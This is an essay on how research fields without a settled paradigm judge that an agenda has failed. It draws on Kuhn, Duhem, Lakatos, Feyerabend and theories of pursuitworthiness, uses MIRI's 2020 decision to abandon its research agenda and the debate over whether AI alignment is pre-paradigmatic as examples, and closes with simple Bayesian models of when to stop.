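# How research fields without a settled paradigm decide that an agenda has failed

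## What it means for a research agenda to fail

A research agenda is a line of research with a goal, a set of assumptions and a list of next steps. In young fields, researchers often drop an agenda even though no experiment has refuted it. In December 2020, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI safe, announced in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research its leaders had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI reported no result that refuted the research. Executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there.

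Soares was judging where a small group should spend its time, and other researchers had no agreed standard for checking that judgement. In the textbook picture of science, by contrast, researchers test a theory's predictions and reject the theory if a prediction proves false. Decisions like Soares's are common in young fields, and historians and philosophers of science worked out why they are hard to assess long before anyone studied AI.

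### Fields without a shared standard of failure

A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose members do not yet share concepts, methods and standards for what counts as progress. The usual account of such fields comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he defines a paradigm as a concrete scientific achievement that draws a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Researchers who learn their trade from the same achievement also pick up the same rules and standards.

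Kuhn's main example is the study of light before Newton. One school took light to be particles coming off bodies, another a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Kuhn writes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to deal with the others or left them for later. Writers on optics had no standard set of methods they all had to use or phenomena they all had to explain.

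This arrangement makes failure hard to establish. If a school may choose its own central phenomena, the cases it cannot explain are minor by its own standards. Electrical research in the early eighteenth century worked the same way. Some experimenters treated attraction and friction as fundamental and put off studying conduction as long as they could. Others, who thought of electricity as a fluid, started from conduction and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Benjamin Franklin's version of the fluid theory eventually won over nearly everyone, though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Most electricians accepted this gap, but it was a serious defect to those who took repulsion to be elementary.

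Kuhn also observed that in such periods evidence of progress is very hard to find except within schools. The same is true of evidence of failure. Members of a school can notice that they are stuck, and they may well be right, but outsiders need not accept their judgment. In a mature field, colleagues by default blame a failed attempt on the researcher's ability, because researchers have used the paradigm to solve many such puzzles before. Kuhn quotes the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools. Without an established paradigm, colleagues cannot tell whether the researcher or the approach is at fault.

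### What a failed prediction refutes

Even a clean experimental failure leaves part of this question open. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out why in an article of 1894, a claim that Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, describes as truly novel at the time. Duhem later built it into *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, which appeared in English in 1954. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, a physicist needs other assumptions as well: about the instruments, the background conditions, the calculation. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the other assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The logic is then:

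- H, A₁, …, Aₙ together imply O.
- O turns out to be false.
- Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Nothing in the argument shows that H is the hypothesis to change. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes Duhem as saying that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

Newton's theory of gravitation and motion shows how differently such cases can turn out. For sixty years the theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the inverse-square law, but in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculation, not the law. Predictions from Newtonian theory also disagreed with the measured speed of sound, until unrelated experiments on heat provided the answer. A discrepancy in the motion of Mercury went away only when Einstein's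 general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Kuhn uses these cases to show how long scientists will tolerate a misfit. They also illustrate Duhem's point, because the fault lay in a different place each time and the misfit alone did not show where.

Gillies separates Duhem's thesis about physics from the philosopher W. V. Quine's, although many writers combine them as the Duhem-Quine thesis. In *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, Joy (1979) argues against the common reading that anyone can save any hypothesis by changing other assumptions. No experiment can refute H in isolation, but this does not guarantee that a believable set of replacements for A₁ to Aₙ exists. For example, a researcher who keeps blaming the instruments will eventually have to explain what is wrong with them, and may have no believable explanation.

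In a mature field, past success helps researchers decide what to doubt first when something goes wrong. Newton's law had worked so well elsewhere that astronomers had good reason to suspect the arithmetic first. A young field lacks this help because its auxiliary assumptions are often as doubtful as the hypothesis itself. Soares faced this problem in 2020, when he did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the work, in the difficulty of the domain, or in the underlying theory. If the difficulty of the domain was to blame, none of the assumptions need have been false, since everyone who tries to build on a correct theory can still fail in the time they have.

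### Believing a theory and working on it

Philosophers distinguish two attitudes that a scientist can take to a theory, which Larry Laudan named acceptance and pursuit. Acceptance means treating the theory as true, and pursuit means judging it worth working on. A theory can merit one without the other. Several eighteenth-century experimenters thought of electricity as a fluid and therefore tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge. Their work was productive whether or not the fluid theory was true. People accepted geometric optics, but as Kuhn notes, it solved its problems so completely that it stopped supplying research questions and became a tool for engineers.

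MIRI's announcement was a decision about what to work on, not a judgment that the underlying theory was false. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue the project would have taken time away from the search for a better one.

The distinction also limits where one of Kuhn's best-known claims applies. He held that scientists reject a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, and that rejecting one without a substitute means leaving science. His claim concerns theories already established across a whole field. A group that merely stops pursuing an agenda needs no successor, and MIRI had none. Its leaders said they were regrouping, and they thought most proposals from other groups were little better. Imre Lakatos and others have proposed tests for when pursuit stops being reasonable. Any such test has to compare the agenda with other uses of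 the same people and money, because the alternatives affect whether a theory is worth working on, though not whether it is true.

### How agendas end

Declared failure is the easiest ending to study, because somebody with authority over the agenda says that it is over, usually with a date and reasons. It is also probably the least typical. Kuhn remarked that explicit admissions of breakdown are extremely rare even among physicists in the middle of a crisis, and researchers who depend on grants have further reasons to keep quiet.

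More often, an agenda fades as its supporters move on, retire or fail to recruit students. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential electrician on the European continent in the middle of the eighteenth century, but Franklin wrote in his memoirs that Nollet lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil. According to Kuhn, this normally happens to the losing schools once a field acquires a paradigm, as many members convert and the profession ignores the work of those who do not. Because nobody announces why an agenda has faded, historians have to reconstruct the reasons, which the participants may never have had to spell out even to themselves.

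Absorption is harder still to classify as failure. The agenda disappears as a separate project, but its ideas survive inside other work, often under another name. The optical schools before Newton all lost in the sense that none of them set the terms for later work, yet Kuhn credits every one of them with concepts, phenomena and techniques that Newton drew on. In 2020, one of MIRI's possible plans for its own project was to carry the theories and insights forward "in a different form". People who track agendas by name will count absorption as a failure, while those who track ideas will count it as a success, and the people involved have an obvious interest in tracking ideas.

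Finally, the organisation behind an agenda can break up. Money runs out, a leader leaves or a parent institution closes the group, and the work stops for reasons that may have little to do with its merits. The loss is worst when the results are unpublished and only a few people know them, because outsiders cannot continue the work. MIRI faced some of this risk in 2020, though it did not break up. Most of its research was private by default, and some of the staff who had worked on the abandoned project left for other jobs.

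These endings can overlap, and one can hide another. A team that has privately lost hope in its agenda may let its funding lapse, and to outsiders the agenda seems to have ended because the team broke up. A list of declared failures will therefore miss many failed agendas, and it will tend to miss those that their supporters found hardest to defend.

### Too early and too late

Researchers abandon an agenda too early if, given the evidence and means available at the time, it had better prospects than what replaced it. They abandon it too late if they continue after the evidence available at the time has shown that their effort would be more useful elsewhere. Both definitions are comparative, so an agenda can go on too long even while it is still producing results. Both also depend on what people could have known when they decided, which includes evidence they could easily have found but didn't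 look for, and excludes evidence that arrived decades later.

The restriction guards against hindsight. An abandoned idea's later success does not by itself show that the people who dropped it made a mistake, because the success may have depended on tools or results that did not exist yet. A physicist who gave up on the discrepancy in the speed of sound early in the eighteenth century would have abandoned a solvable problem, but the solution needed experiments on heat that were made later and for another purpose. A few more years of work on acoustics might have produced nothing. Kuhn describes scientists who, after repeated failures, deliberately label a problem and leave it to a later generation with better instruments, which can be a reasonable decision even when the problem is a good one.

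Hindsight also distorts judgements about whether scientists were right to be patient with a theory. Kuhn writes that astronomers' patience over the moon's perigee "proved justified", since Clairaut found the error in the mathematics. Patience over Mercury would have seemed much the same to astronomers at the time, but there Newton's theory was at fault. If the outcome determined whether patience was justified, the same policy would be wise in one case and foolish in the other. If anything justified the astronomers' patience, it was the theory's record up to then, which they knew in both cases.

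A bad result does not prove that the decision to pursue an agenda was bad. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. An insider's opinion is weak evidence that the bet was good, but it is the right kind of claim, and a critic would have to answer it by showing what MIRI's staff could have known at the time.

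The familiar examples are also a biased sample, so they cannot show how often either mistake occurs. People tell stories about ideas that scientists dropped and later revived, because the revival makes the story worth telling. Hardly anyone will know to look for an idea that deserved more work and never got it, or for one that scientists were right to drop.

### AI alignment and the dispute over the label

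AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and it includes very different kinds of work. Agent foundations, long MIRI's speciality, is mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent, a goal and good reasoning are. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Researchers in one area may see success in another as irrelevant. When MIRI's leaders gave up on their own main project, they remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alternatives.

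Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) explained that researchers lack both the answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems", and that they are trying to solve a problem before it happens, on technology that nobody has built. He thought Kuhn's description of optics before Newton very much applied to the field. Part of this is out of date, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on. But they still disagree about how much experiments on today's systems reveal about more powerful ones, and so about which results should count against an agenda.

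The label "pre-paradigmatic" is slightly misleading on Kuhn's own revised view, though the condition it describes is real. In a 1969 postscript, he wrote that the schools of a field's early period have paradigms too, but that the kind of paradigm changes as the field matures. The later kind identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and assures a clever researcher of success. Alignment has several schools, each with its own exemplary achievements, but none of them can offer that assurance to the whole field.

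In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) objects that one branch, mechanistic interpretability, already has a paradigm, and that its problems with that paradigm amount to a crisis in Kuhn's sense. He argues that the branch took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older approach that studies thinking in terms of networks of simple units. These include the idea that a network spreads a representation over many neurons, and the practice of finding out what a neuron responds to by looking for the inputs that excite it most, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had used on living brains in 1959. Sharkey grants that his conclusion depends on where one places the work, and that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning.

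Sharkey's history is persuasive about concepts and methods, but less so about standards. He lists among the unsolved problems that interpretability researchers have no satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic unit many of them look for inside a network. Without one, researchers will find it hard to agree on when a method for finding features has failed.

Kuhn's scheme may also not suit alignment at all. He drew it from sciences that aim to understand nature, and he made an exception for medicine, technology and law when he described how a paradigm turns a group into a profession. Kuhn wrote that scientists can choose problems they have reason to think they can solve, while engineers and many doctors must work on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools. Alignment looks more like engineering. Its researchers agree fairly well on the goal, AI systems that do what people intend,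 and disagree mostly about how to reach it. An engineering field can do without a shared theory if it has a shared test, such as whether a bridge stands. Alignment has imperfect tests of this kind for existing systems. But it has none for the more powerful systems that worry many of its researchers most until somebody builds them, so the comparison with engineering removes less of the difficulty than it first seems to.

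People also draw different practical advice from the label. Wentworth concluded that researchers must spend a lot of effort explaining their frames to one another to reach a paradigm. Kuhn's own cases suggest that explanation alone does little to bring a field closer to one. Franklin's theory prevailed largely because it explained the Leyden jar, a device that electricians of every school could see and that badly needed explaining. If alignment follows that pattern, it will get common standards of failure when one of its schools solves a problem that the others already recognise as hard. Until then, each school will mostly judge its own agendas, and outsiders will have to decide how far to trust those judgements.

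## The criteria philosophers have proposed

Outsiders could check a school's judgement of its own agenda with a standard that did not depend on belonging to the school. The best-known attempt at such a standard is by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos 1968) addresses a dispute between Kuhn and the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists should propose bold theories and give them up when tests refute them. Kuhn answered that scientists rarely do so. Lakatos agreed with Kuhn on that point, but thought Kuhn's account made changes of theory a matter of mob psychology. He wanted a standard that let scientists keep a theory despite considerable difficulties but still showed when those difficulties had become serious.

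### How a programme progresses or degenerates

Lakatos argued that every theory faces counterexamples from the start. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones as the earth goes round the sun, but astronomers detected no such shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos therefore appraised whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions its supporters have decided not to give up.

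In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The other assumptions behind a prediction, such as the positions and masses of the planets and the behaviour of telescopes, form the protective belt. When a prediction fails, supporters change the belt and leave the core alone. Duhem had shown that logic permits this choice, and Lakatos turned it into a policy, which he called the negative heuristic. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for example, the Newtonian plan is to look for another body pulling on it.

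Lakatos used to illustrate this in lectures with an imaginary planet whose orbit departs from the one Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian astronomer suggests that a small unknown planet is disturbing it, calculates where the unknown planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope shows nothing, so the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, even though it can look like a string of excuses, because each new explanation adds a claim that somebody can check, and any of them might turn out to be a discovery.

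Lakatos called a research programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something that the earlier versions did not, and empirically progressive if some of those new predictions also come true. A programme degenerates if its new versions stop yielding new predictions, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but confirmation only "intermittently", and he never said how long the gaps between confirmations could be.

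One of Lakatos's examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet, which came back where and when he had predicted. His example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, according to Lakatos, they explained the failures afterwards in ways that predicted nothing further.

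Lakatos's scheme depends on what counts as a new prediction. He at first required a fact that nobody yet knew and no rival programme predicted, which stops theorists from taking credit for facts they had built their theories to fit. But under this definition, general relativity got no credit for explaining the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of the planet's orbit nearest the sun, because astronomers had known about that motion for decades. Most people counted the explanation in Einstein's favour.

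Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed a repair, and Lakatos accepted it in a paper they wrote together. Zahar kept the requirement that no rival predict the fact, but he allowed the fact to be already known, provided that scientists had not devised the programme's hard core to explain it. Zahar argued that Mercury's orbit counted as a new fact because Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, and the explanation of the orbit was a by-product.

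Zahar's rule is a sensible repair, but it makes the standard harder for an outsider to apply. Whether an old fact supports a programme now depends on whether the programme's founders were trying to explain that fact, and often only they know. The rule would be of some use to young fields, which tend to have more puzzling observations than predictions, but they would need dated records of which observations their theorists were trying to explain.

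### Programmes that predict nothing

Some agendas are mathematical or philosophical and make no empirical predictions. Lakatos had a test for these too, which he seems to have worked out before his test for science. He developed it in a 1968 essay on Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had tried to build an inductive logic, a system of rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a theory. Most philosophers thought Carnap had won his long debate with Popper over this project. Lakatos accepted that Popper's supposed refutations had all failed and that Carnap was the more careful arguer, but he still concluded that Carnap's programme was in decline.

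He argued that Carnap had to solve several smaller problems to solve his original one. Carnap solved some of them, and the rest raised still smaller problems, which he again partly solved. Because he was always solving something, the programme seemed busy and successful to the people in it. But it had started with the question of how facts can support scientific theories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

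According to Lakatos, a programme that solves a different problem from the one it began with is doing well if the new problem is more interesting or important. It degenerates if the new problems are less interesting than the original. In the extreme case, its members work only on problems "which one has oneself created" while trying to solve the first one.

As it stands, this test would class some very good work as failed, as Lakatos's own account of Newton shows. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun, and he must have known that this was false. He then let the sun and planet revolve around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and replaced the points with solid balls, which raised mathematical difficulties that delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Theoretical difficulties, much more than observations, prompted these changes.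 For years, then, Newton too was working on problems that he had made for himself, and an impatient critic could have said that he had set out to explain the heavens but was now just doing geometry.

Newton had a way back to the original problem, which Lakatos thought Carnap lacked. Newton knew which simplifications he would have to remove and roughly in what order, and every step brought the model closer to the real solar system. A theoretical agenda can therefore be judged by whether its members said in advance which simplifications were temporary, and whether they have since removed any. Carnap's urns were a reasonable place to begin, and the complaint against them is justified only if nobody was getting closer to real scientific theories. It is harder to judge whether a new problem is more interesting than the old one, since members of a programme will usually find their own problems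 interesting, and Lakatos gave no rule for doing so.

Lakatos had a related test for a hard core so general that no observation could contradict it. Followers of Descartes held that nature is a kind of clockwork in which only pushes cause motion. Newton's gravitation seemed to act across empty space, so some of them reinterpreted it as the effect of pushes in a hidden medium. Lakatos was willing to call this progress if it led to new facts, but it led to none, so he dismissed it as a linguistic exercise. The same test applies to any school that restates other people's results in its own vocabulary. The restatement is evidence of progress only if it leads to new facts.

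### Patience, and when it runs out

Lakatos wanted critics to be slow to conclude that a research programme had failed. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that his double-slit experiment decided between the particle and wave theories of light, but physicists accepted this only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and Newton's followers could not match him. Lakatos thought an experiment looks decisive only after one programme has kept advancing for a long time while the other has failed to recover. He also asked critics to be lenient with new programmes, which need time to develop before their record is a good basis for judging them.

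Imre Lakatos's favourite case for patience with a struggling programme was William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. Chlorine was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification. Jean Stas, a chemist who made some of the best measurements, eventually tired of the programme and in 1860 declared the idea without foundation. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that an element can have several forms, now called isotopes, which physical methods can separate but chemical methods cannot. Chlorine's 35.5 is an average over two isotopes.

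According to Lakatos, there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but given the evidence and means of the time, Stas may well have been right to leave it for other work. Further decades of chemical purification would not have produced the answer, which came, as Lakatos himself says, as a side result of work in a distant programme. Lakatos complains that Prout's followers lacked the imagination to try separating elements in powerful centrifuges, but he does not show that anyone in 1860 could have built one powerful enough.

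Lakatos partly conceded the point in a footnote. He wrote that such setbacks lead most individual scientists to leave for programmes that offer "cheaper successes", but that only a naive follower of Popper would conclude that the programme itself was finished. This comes close to separating acceptance from pursuit, since Stas could reasonably stop working on Prout's idea even if others could still reasonably pursue it.

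It is less clear whether scientists need a better rival before they may reject a programme. For theories, Lakatos's rule was "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". However, his harsh verdict on Marxism suggests that people may abandon a badly degenerating programme without a replacement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he held the stricter view about programmes. The looser view better fits decisions about whether to pursue a programme, including MIRI's in 2020.

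### Feyerabend's dilemma

The sharpest critic of these ideas was Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher who dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to him as a "fellow-anarchist". The joke summed up Feyerabend's criticism, which posed a dilemma.

If scientists treat Lakatos's standard as a strict rule, they leave degenerating programmes and grant-givers stop funding them. But by Lakatos's own account such programmes sometimes recover, so a strict rule would have ended some research that later turned out to be among the best, the same fault for which Lakatos had attacked Popper. If scientists may instead carry on with a degenerating programme for as long as they like, the standard gives them no guidance and is hard to tell apart from the slogan "anything goes".

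Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job is to appraise how a programme is doing so far, not to advise scientists or funders what to do about it. His one demand was that supporters of a degenerating programme may continue only if they openly admit that its predictions have failed or that it has stopped producing new ones. Feyerabend was not satisfied, and compared this to a state whose police could call people criminals but never arrest anyone. He had sent Lakatos successive drafts of the argument over about six years, yet Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed answer, only cheerful threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem still open.

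The reply is incomplete as a defence because scientists and funders have to decide, and Lakatos gave them no way to get from the score to a decision. But Feyerabend claimed too much when he said that a standard that prescribes no action is no standard. An honest public score is useful to people who are free to ignore it. A student choosing a supervisor would want to know that a group has made no successful prediction in ten years, and so would a funder who can support only one of two applications. A field can also move most of its people out of a degenerating programme and leave a few in case it recovers.

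The argument against strict rules is also weakened by the fact that it shows only that some programmes recover, not how many. A rule that occasionally ends a good programme could still be worth having if it frees enough people from bad ones, and researchers have used mathematical models of stopping to try to work out that balance. Leaving a programme may also be less final than Feyerabend assumes, because people outside it can sometimes revive it. Prout's idea, for example, recovered even though a leading chemist had abandoned it.

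Later evidence reversed one judgement made with Lakatos's method. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, applied the method to a dispute about why groups differ in average IQ scores. One programme explained the differences by environment and its rival by heredity. Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating, at least compared with the hereditarian one. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large rises in IQ scores between generations in fourteen countries. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

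Flynn's finding shows how badly the score could mislead anyone who took it as advice. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have cut off the programme that soon had the better evidence. Some of that evidence, the older generation's test scores, must already have existed in 1974, but Urbach's method considered only the programmes' past records, which gave nobody a reason to look at it. The finding does not prove that environment explains every difference between groups, and the reversal does not contradict Lakatos, who always allowed for comebacks.

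### Criteria for what to work on

Since the 1970s other philosophers have addressed the decision itself. In a 1977 book, Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, as Fischer recounts in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. He judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by the rate at which it had recently been solving problems. A new theory may have solved far fewer problems in total than its established rival and still be solving them faster. Laudan needed this measure because every new research tradition starts out less acceptable than its rivals, and he did not think that scientists who join one early are being irrational.

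Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, use the history of general relativity to object to the requirement that a theory make progress at a good rate. The theory had a rich first decade after 1915, then a "low-tide" from about 1925 to 1955, when progress stalled and most physicists worked on other things. It revived strongly in the later 1950s. Under that requirement, physicists around 1940 should have judged the theory not worth pursuing. Duerr and Fischer argue that a low rate of progress may simply mean that few people are working on a theory.

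Dividing a theory's rate of progress by the number of people working on it corrects part of this problem. Suppose that sixty physicists solve twelve problems a year with one theory, and three physicists solve one problem a year with another. The first theory's rate is twelve times as high, but the physicists in the smaller group solve more problems each, on average. The correction still doesn't settle the case of general relativity. Physicists may have stayed away because the theory's problems were hard and there was little to observe, in which case the slow progress would have been evidence about the theory after all.

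Later criteria assess an idea's future promise instead of its past record. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, reproduces a list of them that the philosopher Jamie Shaw compiled in 2022. In 1976, Ernan McMullin asked whether an idea is likely to lead to interesting extensions, deal with the field's outstanding problems, unify separate areas or open up new ones. In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt required an idea to be empirically fertile and conceptually viable. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) required potential explanatory power, potential consistency, potential inferential density (roughly, many logical connections between the idea's claims and other knowledge) and a programmatic character, meaning a plan for further work.

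Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, gives as examples of such conditions that a theory is testable, comes with a useful analogy, or suggests new experiments. A theory can meet these conditions without any evidence in its favour, which makes them attractive for a field with few results but also easy to satisfy. Enthusiasts can see potential in almost anything, and none of the conditions specifies how much potential is enough.

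These criteria are also more useful for deciding whether to start an agenda than whether to end one. To use them as grounds for stopping, somebody would have to reapply them every few years and compare the results. If an agenda looked likely to explain five things in its first year and still only looks likely to explain the same five in its eighth, it has not been refuted, but its promise ought to count for less.

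Šešelja and Straßer also give a reason to keep some unpopular agendas going. Scientists have had to replace even very successful theories, and a field that has developed no alternatives will have nothing to use instead. This supports keeping a few people on an agenda that looks second-best, but a field has too few people to do that for every such agenda.

### The economic account

Duerr and Fischer draw on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses are plentiful but testing each one takes time, energy and money. They hold that an agenda is worth pursuing if what scientists can expect to learn from it compares well with the resources it requires. The expected gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the work is to reach them.

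When two projects need the same effort, scientists should prefer the one with the larger expected gain, and when the gains are equal they should prefer the one that needs less effort. Usually both differ, so scientists have to weigh gain against effort. Duerr and Fischer suggest judging the gains by the virtues that a finished theory would probably have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and coherence with other knowledge. They count mainly mental effort against a project, including the worth of the ideas that scientists neglect in the meantime. An idea takes less effort to pursue if it is simple, if it resembles something researchers already know how to handle, or if it has a strong positive heuristic in Lakatos's sense, meaning guidance on what to do next. Duerr and Fischer leave out money and equipment but hope to add them later.

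The account improves on Lakatos on the point Feyerabend criticised, because it is meant as advice. It also compares an agenda with its alternatives, which is necessary for judging whether someone stopped too early or too late. A poor record counts against an agenda, but low costs or a very large possible gain can outweigh it.

For a young field, the weak point of Duerr and Fischer's proposal is how evaluators weigh the virtues. They do not think that scientists can reduce this to a calculation. They ask for an expert and impartial evaluator, whose ranking of the virtues must fit with that person's general views about science and with a stock of exemplary achievements, such as Bohr's model of the atom or the theory of relativity. They expect evaluators to reach fairly similar rankings, because most scientists would choose similar exemplars. But a pre-paradigmatic field lacks shared exemplars,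 so evaluators from different schools could follow the procedure faithfully and reach very different rankings. Duerr and Fischer accept that rational people may disagree about which approaches to pursue, and they regard this as a strength because it leads a field to try several. That is a reasonable defence of variety, but it does not help a funder who has to choose between evaluators.

### Do such criteria defeat themselves?

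Shaw raises a more basic objection, which he takes from Feyerabend. *What Should We Do in Science?* sets it out at length. People have to judge an idea's promise by their current knowledge and standards, together called the existing cognitive horizon, but successful research can change that horizon. Galileo's work fitted badly with the accepted knowledge of his day, and judges applying the standards of the time might well have stopped it. A project, or discoveries elsewhere, may overturn any benchmark used to assess it. The right standards would be those that exist after the research is done. Shaw concludes that, if Feyerabend is right, people can tell only in retrospect what was worth pursuing.

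In response, Virmajoki's *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures* (2023) proposes that philosophers construct scenarios of how science might develop and judge the criteria against them. For instance, a criterion that works only if current theories survive has a narrower scope than one that would also work in a crisis. The blog essay makes the same case and also objects that Shaw assumes science will change radically, which may or may not happen, and that people must foresee the results of research to judge it. Funders of nuclear fusion experiments don't know whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they can reasonably expect the experiments to help answer that question.

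The fusion reply is more helpful, because no one can tell from a list of scenarios which one to plan for. Shaw's argument that any standard might be overturned also shows only that judgements of promise are fallible, which doesn't make them worthless. He allows that people can predict the course of research with some success in some settings. His objection is a serious one in a young field, though, because standards there change often and a criterion borrowed from today's most successful school may look narrow in ten years.

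### What a field without agreed predictions can use

Lakatos's main test is the hardest to apply in a field without a settled paradigm, because it requires new predictions and some agreement about whether they came true, and such a field may have neither. A school can still make predictions by its own standards and publish them before the results are in. Rivals may say that the predictions were about the wrong things, but they can at least see whether the predictions came true by the school's standards.

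The test Lakatos used on Carnap requires no predictions. An outsider can take the founding statement of an agenda, list the problems its members are working on now, and ask how solving them would help with the original problem. In *Theorizing as Problem Solving*, Bhardwaj et al. (2025) defend a similar standard for academic fields that develop theories, under which a programme deserves pursuit if it deals effectively with the problems it was devised for. Some founding statements are too vague to compare with current work, and critics can reasonably object to that vagueness. In *Sins of inquiry* (2022), DiMarco and Khalifa allow such complaints. They treat research as asking and answering questions under norms that researchers can break, so critics can fault a project for how it handles its question even when nobody knows the answer.

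Laudan's rate of problem-solving is also usable, but the result depends on whose problems count. If each school counts its own, each will report good progress. The count means more when it includes only problems that at least one rival school also recognises, as electrical researchers of every school recognised the puzzle of the Leyden jar. Some young agendas will then score zero, and Lakatos's plea for leniency applies to them for a while.

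Schools that disagree about theories may still agree about which experiments are worth doing. Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, extends the economic account to experiments and proposes virtues such as a clear signal, precision and simplicity of design. Some experiments are worth doing whatever the result. From the 1980s until the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists argued that collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether or not the particle appeared. Few young fields can make such a strong case. But if a school wants others to take its agenda seriously, they can ask which result would make it stop. If no experiment the school proposes could produce such a result, its rivals have little reason to wait for the data.

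## Mathematical models of when to stop

Waiting for data costs time, and in a simple enough case a researcher can calculate how long to wait. Suppose that an agenda is either sound, so that work on it will eventually succeed, or unsound, so that it never will. Let p be the initial probability that the agenda is sound, and r its yearly success rate if it is. A sound agenda goes t years without a success with probability exp(−rt), and an unsound one is certain to. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the agenda is sound after t years without success is:

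p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p)

Nobody has measured p or r for a real agenda, so any numbers in the formula are illustrative. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, a sound agenda takes five years on average to succeed, and five years without success reduce the probability that the agenda is sound from 0.5 to about 0.27. In a slower field with r = 0.05, the average is twenty years, so the same five years without success are weak evidence against the agenda and reduce the probability only to about 0.44.

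A slow agenda may still be a poor one to stay with, because the choice of what to pursue depends on the current chance of success, which is the success rate multiplied by the current probability that the agenda is sound. After five years without success, that chance is about 5 per cent a year for the fast agenda (0.2 × 0.27) and about 2 per cent for the slow one (0.05 × 0.44). A researcher should then prefer to work on the fast agenda, even though the slow one is more likely to be sound.

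Supporters of an agenda without a success may reply that the work is just slower than they had hoped. If they began with p = 0.5 and thought the two success rates equally likely, the probability that the agenda is sound after five years without a success is 0.36, rather than 0.27. But the chance of success has fallen from about 6 per cent a year to under 4, so the reply supports continued belief in the agenda much more than continued work on it.

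### The rule for one researcher

A researcher choosing among several independent agendas, with success equally valuable in each, should always work on the one with the highest current chance of success. Suppose the available time is divided into short slices. Each slice spent on an agenda without success lowers the chance that the next slice on it will succeed, and leaves the other agendas' chances unchanged. The slices for each agenda therefore form a list, from most to least promising. The researcher fails only if every slice fails, so the best plan for fifty slices is to take the fifty most promising ones from all the lists. Because each list starts with its most promising slice, the researcher can do this by always taking the most promising next slice.

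The same argument shows that a deadline makes no difference here. The best plan for a hundred slices begins with the best plan for fifty, so a researcher with ten years left should spend the first five in the same way as a researcher who has only five. In *Total optimality of incrementally optimal allocations*, Stone (1973) proved a general result of this kind for searches for a stationary object with limited effort.

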